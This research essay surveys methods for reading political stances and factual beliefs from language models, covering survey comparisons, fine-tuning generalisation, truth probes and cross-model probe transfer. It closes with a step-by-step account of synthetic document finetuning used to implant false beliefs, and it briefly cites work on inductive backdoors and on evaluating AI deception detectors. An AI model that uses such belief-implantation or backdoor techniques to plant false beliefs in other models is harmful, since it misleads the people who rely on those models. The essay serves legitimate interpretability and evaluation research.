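The scores correlated at 0.458 with the answers each outlet's audience gave to 32 Pew Research Center survey questions, so they account for about a fifth of the variation in those answers. For the original BERT, the correlation was 0.274. When Chu and colleagues counted only the exact target word, the correlation fell to 0.190, so adding the probabilities of synonyms, such as "required" for "necessary", helped more than training on the news did. Rewording the prompts had a smaller effect. The correlation was 0.500 after replacing words with similar ones and 0.406 after translating the prompts into Dutch and back.

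The correlation was only 0.104 for consumer confidence. It was 0.264 for questions about the country's economic future and 0.129 for questions about the respondent's own. Chu and colleagues suggest that people judge their own finances from experience, which the news does not report. A survey is therefore an imperfect standard for checking what a model learned from a corpus, because the respondents have also learned things from outside the corpus.

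In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) on each of six similarly sized corpora of news or Reddit posts from the left, centre and right. They then gave the models the political compass test, an online questionnaire that places respondents on a social and an economic axis, each running from −10 to 10, based on their responses to 62 statements. RoBERTa filled the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the total probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" with that of words like "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote free replies, which a classifier marked as for or against.

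Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit corpora moved the score by 1.60 points and news corpora by 0.64. More partisan text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes. Because RoBERTa and GPT-2 were queried in different ways, a gap between their scores could come from the method as well as the model, so comparisons between copies of one model are safer.

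Feng and colleagues also looked for effects beyond political questions by training the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech. The left-news copy scored 89.93 on posts attacking Black people, and the right-Reddit copy scored 88.03. On posts attacking white people, they scored 86.22 and 86.86, respectively. These gaps are small, but survey wording can't have caused them.

### How far a shift spreads

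More recent work also measures the training corpora. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models chosen because their training corpora do not overlap. A classifier counted how many sampled documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as stricter migration rules. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across the eight policies, the stance of the training text and the stance of the models had a correlation of 0.88, and most of the base models already showed this relationship.

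That correlation is strong, but it mainly shows that models' policy stances resemble those in their training text. The stances in the three corpora were very similar, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them. So the result is weak evidence of whether a difference between two corpora would reappear as a difference between two models.

Some researchers create the difference deliberately by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small set of examples). In 2025 Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos built a dataset covering a range of positions from the progressive left to the conservative right, rather than a simple left–right split. Its tasks include ranking statements and filling gaps in party manifestos.

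*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) tested how far such a difference spreads. The researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then asked them direct political questions and broader questions about worldview, and finally gave them a task that measures gender bias. The fine-tuning shifted answers less as the questions moved further in meaning from the training conversations, but it still affected the gender-bias task. The researchers also used synthetic document finetuning on claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not answers to more distant questions or results on later tasks.

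A researcher who asks only distant questions could therefore miss a real difference. That risk may be greater for A and B, since a pretraining corpus consists mostly of documents rather than people stating their opinions in conversation.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that the effects of fine-tuning spread more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that were defensible but leaned right or left. The models' answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. The two studies differ less than this suggests, because the largest shifts in GPT-4.1 were also on ideological topics, and answers to a control question about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing barely changed.

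GPT-4.1 had evidently already learned which views tend to go together, and fine-tuning on the economics answers strengthened that pattern without teaching the model anything about crime. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, its answers moved in the same direction, though less far. After fine-tuning, an answer on an untrained topic may therefore reflect the older corpus more than the new one.

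The model trained on right-leaning economics gave more extreme answers than the original, whether the prompt invited hard-left or hard-right views. On hard-left prompts, a judge model scored it 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original. On hard-right prompts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.09. Leading prompts do not explain the whole effect, because 28 per cent of the right-trained model's answers to eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" were also extreme, compared with none of the original's.

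Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, shows why two trained models should be compared with each other as well as with the original model. He trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers changed substantially from the original's, but they were usually similar to each other. Comparing each copy only with the original might have suggested that it had adopted the politics of its teams' region.

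### Scoring an answer and writing one

The way models are queried can reverse their ranking. *Chronologic* contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes a source, such as a 1924 radio textbook, and asks for an answer that fits it. For open models, *Chronologic* compares the probability per token of the authentic answer with that of several wrong or anachronistic ones. In a second version, models write their own answers and Claude models judge the substance.

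The table covers two of the three groups of questions. The likelihood columns show the percentage of questions on which the authentic answer was the most probable option. The written columns show the judges' scores out of 100, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

| Model | Missing passages, likelihood | Missing passages, written | Knowledge, likelihood | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
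| talkie, base | 39.5 | 1.5 | 44.0 | 20.3 |
| talkie, tuned for conversation | 37.4 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 22.6 |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | – | 34.1 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 7.3 | 37.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | – | 34.4 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 93.0 | – | 96.1 |

The two versions of talkie learned only from text printed before 1931. They led the open models overall when the researchers scored answers by likelihood, but fell far behind commercial models when they had to write. On the hardest writing tasks, which asked for a passage suited to a particular author or character, the tuned talkie scored 32.9, while the top scorer, GPT-5.6, reached 71.7.

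Free writing tests whether a model can follow instructions and produce at least one suitable answer. GPT-6 Astra can do this without holding the beliefs of 1884, just as model B can continue a treatise from 1850. *Chronologic* therefore recommends using likelihood to study how probabilities were distributed in a period's writing, although no model has yet scored well enough to be a reliable basis for such research.

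Likelihood scores can also mislead because they depend partly on style. In the two Qwen rows, fine-tuning this modern model on period text raised its score on missing passages from 8.6 to 36.2, while its knowledge score fell slightly, because it had mostly learned the period's writing style. The answers to the missing-passage questions are long enough for style to decide which is most probable, and models trained on modern text can do worse than chance on them because they find a modern imitation more probable than the authentic sentence. Knowledge answers tend to be shorter, so talkie's lead of about ten points over its twin on those questions is better evidence of a difference in content.

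I would therefore start by comparing the likelihoods that A and B assign to short answers written in the same style. Their free answers are a useful second test if both models can follow the instruction equally well.

### When one question is really two

Even a well-chosen query can mean different things to the two models, and an example from *Chronologic* shows that wording alone can cause this. A medical textbook of 1888 explained that "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", and a modern model wrote that "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation". Both sentences mean that the heart moves the blood, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. If a researcher tested A with the second sentence, its surprisal would be high, which could be mistaken for doubt that the heart pumps blood.

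The usual remedy is to ask each question in several paraphrases. Ceron and colleagues combined six versions of each statement, including a negation and an inverted version, with 12 different instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. But averaging the answers only removes wording effects that differ between paraphrases. If the paraphrases all come from a modern dictionary or translation program, they may all be equally unlike the language of an old corpus. For A, at least half of the paraphrases should come from period writing.

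Paraphrasing doesn't help when a word has changed its meaning. In older writing, "malaria" could mean the bad air itself, so A and B may be answering questions about different things. Jiang and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem. The survey's terms "whites" and "blacks" also occurred in names, such as that of a clothing company, so they used "White people" and "Black people" instead. One can also describe an illness rather than name it, for instance as a fever that returns every third day. The description may still cover slightly different illnesses in each corpus, and a physician of 1850 would have grouped illnesses differently from a modern one.

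Ignorance is harder to recognise, because the formula always returns a number. A model that has learned nothing about a disease may score 0.5, or 0.8 because one completion contains more common words. Anchor statements help. If A also fails on medical facts that both corpora state plainly, its answer about malaria deserves little weight. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* applies a similar check to altered models by tracking control beliefs that should stay the same, and they mostly did in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Anchors need to match the contested claim in difficulty and in how often the corpora discuss it, but statements that everyone agrees on tend to be common and easy, and an obscure claim may have no suitable anchors.

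Researchers can also allow "insufficient information" as an answer. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions for which this is the correct answer, such as one that asks for a 1924 textbook's account of the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna, about two decades before such antennas existed. This tests whether a model can identify questions that nobody in the period could have answered, which is different from identifying questions it can't answer itself. For a base model, "insufficient information" is also just another possible completion, and the phrase may be rare in an old corpus. Asking about an invented disease would be a useful control. If A confidently attributes that disease to marsh air too, its answer about malaria shows little more than a general tendency to give marsh air as a cause of disease.

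Forced-choice questions hide both ignorance and mixed views. The political compass offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Chu and colleagues replaced a scale from "definitely true" to "not true" with a choice between two words. Including negated statements at least exposes a model that agrees with everything, since its answers to a statement and its denial cancel out and its average stance is near zero. But an undecided or ignorant model can also average zero, so the researcher has to look at the separate answers.

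Letting models reply freely avoids the forced choice, but their replies may not answer the question. When Feng and colleagues gave GPT-2 the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, it replied with a remark about women entrepreneurs and the hiring of white men. Feng and colleagues discarded replies on which their classifier had low confidence. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it can remove more answers from the weaker of two models. Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one. When *Chronologic* offered reasoning models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time. A multiple-choice score therefore doesn't show what a model would write if it weren't given options.

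The most persistent problem is that models imitate the kind of author their prompt or training data suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-3 Curie, an older OpenAI model trained on neither party's set of tweets, also got 28 of the 30 survey items right when they began the prompt with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican" and used the best wording. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* reports that a model fine-tuned to give outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The bird names contained no information about telegraphs and only indicated what kind of author to expect.

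Varying the supposed author shows how much a model's answers depend on imitation. *Chronologic* similarly gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of their sources. Its score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so a good part of its answers depended on whom it was supposed to imitate. If A gives marsh air as the cause regardless of the supposed author, while B does so only when the prompt is dated 1850, the models differ in more than their response to one kind of author. Even then, A may have learned only that everyone in its corpus gives this explanation, and rewording the question cannot rule that out.

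## How are beliefs read from a model's activations, and can two readings be compared?

A researcher who has a model's weights can apply a truth probe to the activations the model produces while it processes a statement. The result does not depend on how the model phrases its answers, but the wording of the statement still matters.

### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built truth probes for Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They started with labelled statements with a fixed pattern, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial, so that the models had very probably learned which were true.

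The next step is to choose an activation, usually the one at the last token because it can reflect the whole statement. To find a suitable layer, Marks and Tegmark asked a model with 13 billion parameters to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced single activations with those from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In some layers, replacing the activation at the end of the statement moved the answer towards TRUE. For this model they used the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

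The third step is to find a direction. Let $x_i$ be the activation for statement $i$ after subtracting the average over all statements, and let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the averages for true and false statements. The difference-of-means probe is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(x) = \theta^\top x, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(s(x)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

The score $s$ measures how far an activation lies along the direction, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression instead searches for the vector $w$ that makes the labels most probable, by minimising

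$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log \sigma(w^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(w^\top x_i)\right) \right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The two methods can give different directions. If the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for some other property, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap because this classifies better. The tilted direction may no longer be the one that the model uses.

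The probe must then be tested on statements it was not fitted to. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 statements, even a random one. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested them on the other 20 per cent. They also tested the probes on other subjects. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

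The last step is an activation intervention. Marks and Tegmark added $\theta$ to the activations of false statements, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. Let $D$ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answers, with $D_+$ for true statements, $D_-$ for false ones and $D_-^*$ for false ones after the intervention. The effect is

$$E = \frac{D_-^* - D_-}{D_+ - D_-}$$

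An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and 1 means the model labeled the false statements true as confidently as it did the true ones. A reverse experiment subtracted $\theta$ from true statements. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on the Spanish statements.

| Text used to find the direction | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false | Difference of means, false to true | Difference of means, true to false |
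|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means directions changed the answers far more. The direction in the last row also had a large effect, even though it came from nonfactual text with a likely or an unlikely last word. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so this intervention cannot fully separate them. Negated statements separate them better, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. The probes fitted to likely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements.

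### Finding a direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS would suit models A and B well because the probe would not be trained on modern judgments about malaria.

CCS answers each question both ways, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then fits a probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two versions minimise the average over all questions of

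$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The formula does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a consistent probe has the same loss if all its true and false labels are swapped. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50 per cent in their tests.

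Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe fitted with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. GPT-J was the only model tested that, like those discussed here, predicts each token from the ones before it, and CCS was only 61.7 per cent accurate on it.

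In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), the philosophers who later proposed the four criteria for belief, tried CCS on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using plain sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. Most detected whether a sentence contained a negation, even though the researchers had subtracted the average activations.

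Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better normalisation would not be enough, because many properties are as consistent as truth. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe for "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency condition perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that normalisation removes only the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

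### Why negation defeats some probes

Probes trained with labels also did poorly on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tried to fix theirs by adding the unnegated facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53 to 60 per cent.

Later work accounts for part of this failure. Bürger and colleagues proposed that a statement's activation contains two directions related to truth:

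$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. True and false affirmative sentences differ along $t_G + t_P$, while true and false negated sentences differ along $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the dot product of these two vectors is $|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$. This is negative when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, so a probe fitted to affirmative sentences then marks true negated sentences as false.

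Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance depends on the layer. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted to sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4. In layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, so they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. In the middle layers, the general direction $t_G$ dominated, and the probes worked on both the original and negated sentences.

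This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used the last layers of their model. But their statements were more varied, and their probes were small neural networks, which can fit accidental patterns more easily than linear probes can. Poulis and colleagues found that even good linear probes performed worse when judging a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic. Because the best layer may differ between A and B, it makes sense to fit probes at every layer of each model.

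Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turned consistency under negation into a measurement. They appended "Yes" and "No" to a statement $x$ and to its opposite $\bar{x}$, fitted a CCS probe, and computed a contradiction index:

$$CI = p(x^+)\,p(\bar{x}^+) + p(x^-)\,p(\bar{x}^-)$$

If the probe gives 0.85 for agreeing with a statement and 0.88 for agreeing with its opposite, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.77. With 0.92 and 0.14, it is 0.20. A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement also has an index of 0.5, so a middling index can mean that the probe doesn't separate agreement from disagreement. Sadiekh and colleagues used harmful and harmless claims about social groups, not factual claims. The check is still useful for the malaria claim, though a low index would show only that the probe detects something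 consistent.

### Readable but unused

Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe can extract an accurate answer from information that the model itself uses in another way, or not at all. They give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses each tip can make accurate forecasts using only the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

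*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested how far a probe's readings can differ from a model's own outputs during training. Xun fitted logistic-regression probes to Pythia models of six sizes at eight points in their training, on four kinds of narrow question-answering task. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. The largest model's own outputs had an AUROC of 0.524 at the start, hardly better than guessing, and reached 0.909 only at the end. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, moving activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving them in random directions. In four of the other five, all early in training, it pushed the answers the wrong way.

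These results show that an accurate probe may give no control over the model, but they do not show that the model did not use the information. Xun used logistic-regression directions, which had much less effect than difference-of-means directions in the 13-billion-parameter model that Marks and Tegmark tested. A probe that succeeds when the model can barely answer may also be detecting a simple feature of the prompt. Xun rates his replication on two OLMo-2 models as weak. The intervention on model A should therefore be run with both kinds of direction before concluding that the model does not use what the probe finds.

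### When the labels are today's truths

A probe fitted with labels learns whatever property of the statements predicts those labels. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit almost any usable set of statements, such as "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements can't separate truth from "commonly believed", which is the difference one would want to see in model A.

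One standard safeguard is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to study probes for grammar. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and fits the probe again:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

One could check a truth probe by choosing "true" or "false" at random for each city, training the probe with that label on every sentence about the city, and testing it on new sentences about the same cities. A probe that predicts these random labels nearly as accurately as it predicts the real ones is flexible enough to memorise, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

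*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in this reasoning. Its probe was 74.48 per cent accurate on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. The random labels were assigned by word, so the probe could predict them because activations record which word the model is processing. More importantly for beliefs, a control task can't detect a probe that has learned to identify what is commonly believed. That property matches the real labels but not the random ones, so the probe would still have high selectivity.

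Labelling statements by what is now known creates another problem when a model was trained on an old corpus. Suppose that the probe's training set has 100 medical claims and that model A's corpus contradicts the modern view on 30 of them. A probe that read A's beliefs perfectly would be only 70 per cent accurate against those labels. If modern vocabulary alone predicted 80 per cent of the labels, logistic regression would tend to favour vocabulary over belief, and the researcher would mistake the higher accuracy for a better probe.

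Fitting the probe to the 30 claims, labelled according to the old corpus, would make it fit A better, but the researcher would then have supplied the beliefs the probe is meant to find. Fitting the probe only to anchor statements is safer, though it might still detect whatever appears often in the corpus. To check, one could collect claims that authors in the old corpus repeat in order to reject them, such as folk cures that medical books regularly mention and dismiss. If the probe marks these claims as true, it is measuring repetition.

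A model's truth direction may follow what its corpus treats as true more than what is actually true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appeared together and false statements appeared together. The model first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false, because identifying which kind of passage it was in helped it predict what came next. In A's corpus, the miasma theory appears in textbooks beside correct anatomy, so by this mechanism A would group the theory with the true statements.

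Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, suggest a way to test this more directly. Their encoding probe does the reverse of an ordinary probe, reconstructing a model's activations from known features of the input. They remove one feature at a time and measure how much less of the variation in the activations the probe explains. In a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent, but removing the sounds harmed the reconstruction more than removing the speaker did. Shen and colleagues tested speech models and BERT, but did not study truth.

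For model A, the features could include the words of a statement, whether it is negated, whether it is judged true today, and whether it is judged true in the old corpus. If removing the old judgment makes the reconstruction worse while removing today's does not, A's activations reflect the judgments in its corpus. This test would need many claims on which the two judgments differ, and somebody would have to work out how each claim is judged in the old corpus.

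### One probe for two related models

When A and B start as copies of one checkpoint and then receive different further training, their activations begin in the same coordinates. A researcher can therefore fit a probe to the original model and apply it unchanged to both copies. This assumes that further training changed where statements fall along the probe's direction, but not the direction itself.

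The assumption held well in *Social Priors* (2026), which fitted one truth direction to the model Qwen3-32B and applied it to 15 fine-tuned versions. On 200 new statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. The direction is therefore good for comparing groups of statements but less reliable for a single claim. With a threshold at which only 1 per cent of the false statements were classified as true, a median of just half of the true ones were. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also applied frozen probes to fine-tuned models. It first checked them on new datasets in the original models, where the AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B.

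Where one reads the activations in the text also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using probes for who had written a text. Probes trained on the base models worked almost as well on the post-trained models when applied to activations within the text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, authorship was harder to read after post-training in four of six model families, even with new probes.

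A probe is more likely to fail after longer training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to models still in training were performing at nearly chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases. A probe may therefore remain usable after training on a few thousand added documents but not after continued training on a whole corpus.

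A good AUROC also doesn't show that scores from two copies of a model are comparable, because it depends only on how the statements rank. If further training adds the same amount to every statement's score, the AUROC stays the same, but a disputed claim's score could move from below zero to above it. So the researcher has to score anchor statements in each copy, even when using the same probe on both.

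### Models trained separately

If two models, A and B, are trained separately, nothing makes the 17th number in A's activations correspond to the 17th in B's, and their activations may not even contain the same number of values. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) applied probes from Vicuna-7B to the unrelated Mistral-7B. The probes measured whether parts of the network kept to the information in the prompt. Their scores correlated at only 0.10 with those of Mistral's own probes. Rotating one model's activations to match the other's improved the agreement, but it was still lower than the agreement between related models.

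The simplest solution is to fit a separate probe to each model on the same anchor statements, which requires no common coordinates. However, this assumes that both probes measure the same property. The probe for A might measure whether a statement is commonly made, while the probe for B measures whether it is easy to verify. Both could be equally accurate on the anchors and still differ on malaria for a reason unrelated to belief.

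The alternative is to fit a linear map between the models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives both models the same neutral text and estimates

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\, h_A + b_{A\to B}$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two activations for the same text. To use a probe $w_A$ from model A in model B, one first translates B's activations back into A's coordinates with a map $M_{B\to A}$. The score is then $w_A^\top M_{B\to A} h_B$ plus a constant, so the probe for B is

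$$w_{A\to B} = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A$$

An intervention direction transfers differently from a probe. Adding a vector $v_A$ in A corresponds to adding $M_{A\to B}v_A$ in B. Suppose B has the same two coordinates as A but stretches the first by ten. A probe (1, 1) in A becomes (0.1, 1) in B to offset the stretching, while an intervention (1, 1) becomes (10, 1). The two rules give the same result only if the map is a rotation. Someone who transferred an intervention by the probe's rule might wrongly conclude that B does not use the information.

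Such maps can work well between models trained on similar text. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The moved probes were about as accurate as probes fitted to the larger model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) moved vectors that raise the probability of a chosen word between models from different families. Rotating these vectors worked about as well as using a more flexible map, and in late layers the moved vectors were as effective as the receiving model's own.

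A map's test accuracy can also overstate how well it preserves beliefs. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps with up to about 4.2 million parameters (2,048 × 2,048) from only 128 texts. For new texts, the mapped activation was closest to the correct one of 32 candidates 70 to 97 per cent of the time. But recognising a text requires only its subject and wording, and a map could preserve those while losing whether the model treats the text as true.

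The main difficulty for A and B is that the map assumes they share concepts. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) states that its own version of the method assumes different models use exactly the same ones. Training on corpora from different centuries is likely to violate this assumption most on the disputed subjects. For example, B has presumably learned something about the malaria parasite that has no counterpart in A.

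The text used to fit the map has to leave out the disputed subject. If it includes "bad air causes malaria", the map will be fitted to turn A's activation for that sentence into B's. B's probe would then mark the sentence as false in both models, hiding the disagreement. Leaving the subject out means the researcher has to assume that a map fitted to other subjects also holds for this one. If separate probes and a mapped probe agree about malaria, the result is more credible because the two methods fail for different reasons.

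### Putting two scores on one scale

In this made-up example, separate probes for A and B give these average scores to medical anchor statements and to the claim that bad air causes malaria.

| | True anchors | False anchors | Disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| Model B | 9 | −3 | −0.6 |

The scores 1.4 and −0.6 can't be compared directly. Doubling a probe's vector doubles every score without changing the vector's direction, and the zero point depends on which statements the researcher averaged when centring the activations. For the same reasons, the lower score of the true anchors in A (2.0, against 9 in B) doesn't show that A holds them less firmly.

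The anchors provide a common scale. If $m_T$ and $m_F$ are a model's average scores for true and false anchors, the calibrated score of a claim with raw score $s$ is

$$c = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

In A this gives (1.4 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, and in B it gives (−0.6 + 3) / (9 + 3) = 2.4 / 12 = 0.2. The claim scores 2.4 points above the false anchors in both models, which is four fifths of the distance to the true anchors in A and one fifth in B. Multiplying all of one model's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves $c$ unchanged.

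The same scale makes interventions comparable. One unit is the distance from the average false anchor to the average true one, which is how Marks and Tegmark set the size of their interventions. In the barracks test, lowering the claim's reading by 0.8 units in A should make A process the claim like a typical falsehood.

Rescaling can't show that the two probes measure the same property. It also assumes that the anchors are equally familiar to both models. If A's corpus had covered the true anchors so poorly that they averaged only 1.4, the disputed claim would have a calibrated score of 1.0 even though A's activation for it hadn't changed. Equal distances along the direction may not mean equal differences in confidence, so a score of 0.8 can't be read as a probability of 80 per cent.

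The interpretation of a score can depend on the spread of the anchors, which their averages don't show. If A's true anchors range from 0.5 to 3.5 and its false ones from −2.5 to 0.5, a score of 1.4 is well within the true group. If the false ones extend to 2, the same score could belong to either group.

Two more statements would test the calibration. The denial, "bad air does not cause malaria", should score about 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and the claim that bad air causes an invented disease should score well below 0.8 in A.

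## Do models trained on false documents come to believe them?

When a probe or a set of prompts indicates that models A and B disagree about malaria, there is no independent record of their beliefs to check the result against. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) comes close to providing such a record, because the experimenter chooses the false claim that the added documents presuppose and keeps an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. A good measure of belief should show a large difference between the finetuned model and the copy on that claim, smaller differences on claims that follow from it, and none on unrelated subjects.

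Training models on false documents is the cleanest test of the methods so far, but the experimenter knows only what the documents claimed, not what the model learned from them. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, researchers check whether synthetic document finetuning worked by using essentially the same methods they would use to check any other belief. If a measure shows no change, either the measure or the training may have failed. Agreement between different measures therefore matters a lot, and they often disagree.

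### Writing a false world

The standard procedure comes from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. In one such world, bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, when the usual advice is 350°F, and put frozen butter in the batter. A language model lists the key facts in the description. For each fact, it proposes kinds of document that might mention it, then plans, writes and revises particular documents. Wang and colleagues then finetuned a model on 40,000 of these documents as if they were more pretraining text. Their main model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

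They first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief, but later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted that context, and revision had mainly repaired the contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision increased belief only modestly.

Wang and colleagues used four behavioural tests. The easiest is a factual question with four options, and the model scores if it picks the one that fits the false claim. Another offers only the true answer and the false one. A third is an open question, and a judge model decides whether the reply fits the true or the false version. In the hardest, called Generative Distinguish, the model reads descriptions of both the true and the false world and reasons about which is more likely to be real.

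The original models scored above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the four-option questions, because the wording sometimes gave the answer away. On open questions about recent events, the original models declined to answer about half the time and the finetuned models about a fifth of the time. The score for these open questions counts only replies that gave an answer, so it compares the original and finetuned models on partly different sets of replies.

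By these tests, SDF inserted all but the least plausible claims. Scores on Generative Distinguish fell steadily as the claims became harder to believe. Results were mixed for a Haiku model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. The model used the inverse cube law when given a physics problem, but chose the inverse square law when shown both and asked which was real. Either test alone would have made the model's belief look more settled than it was.

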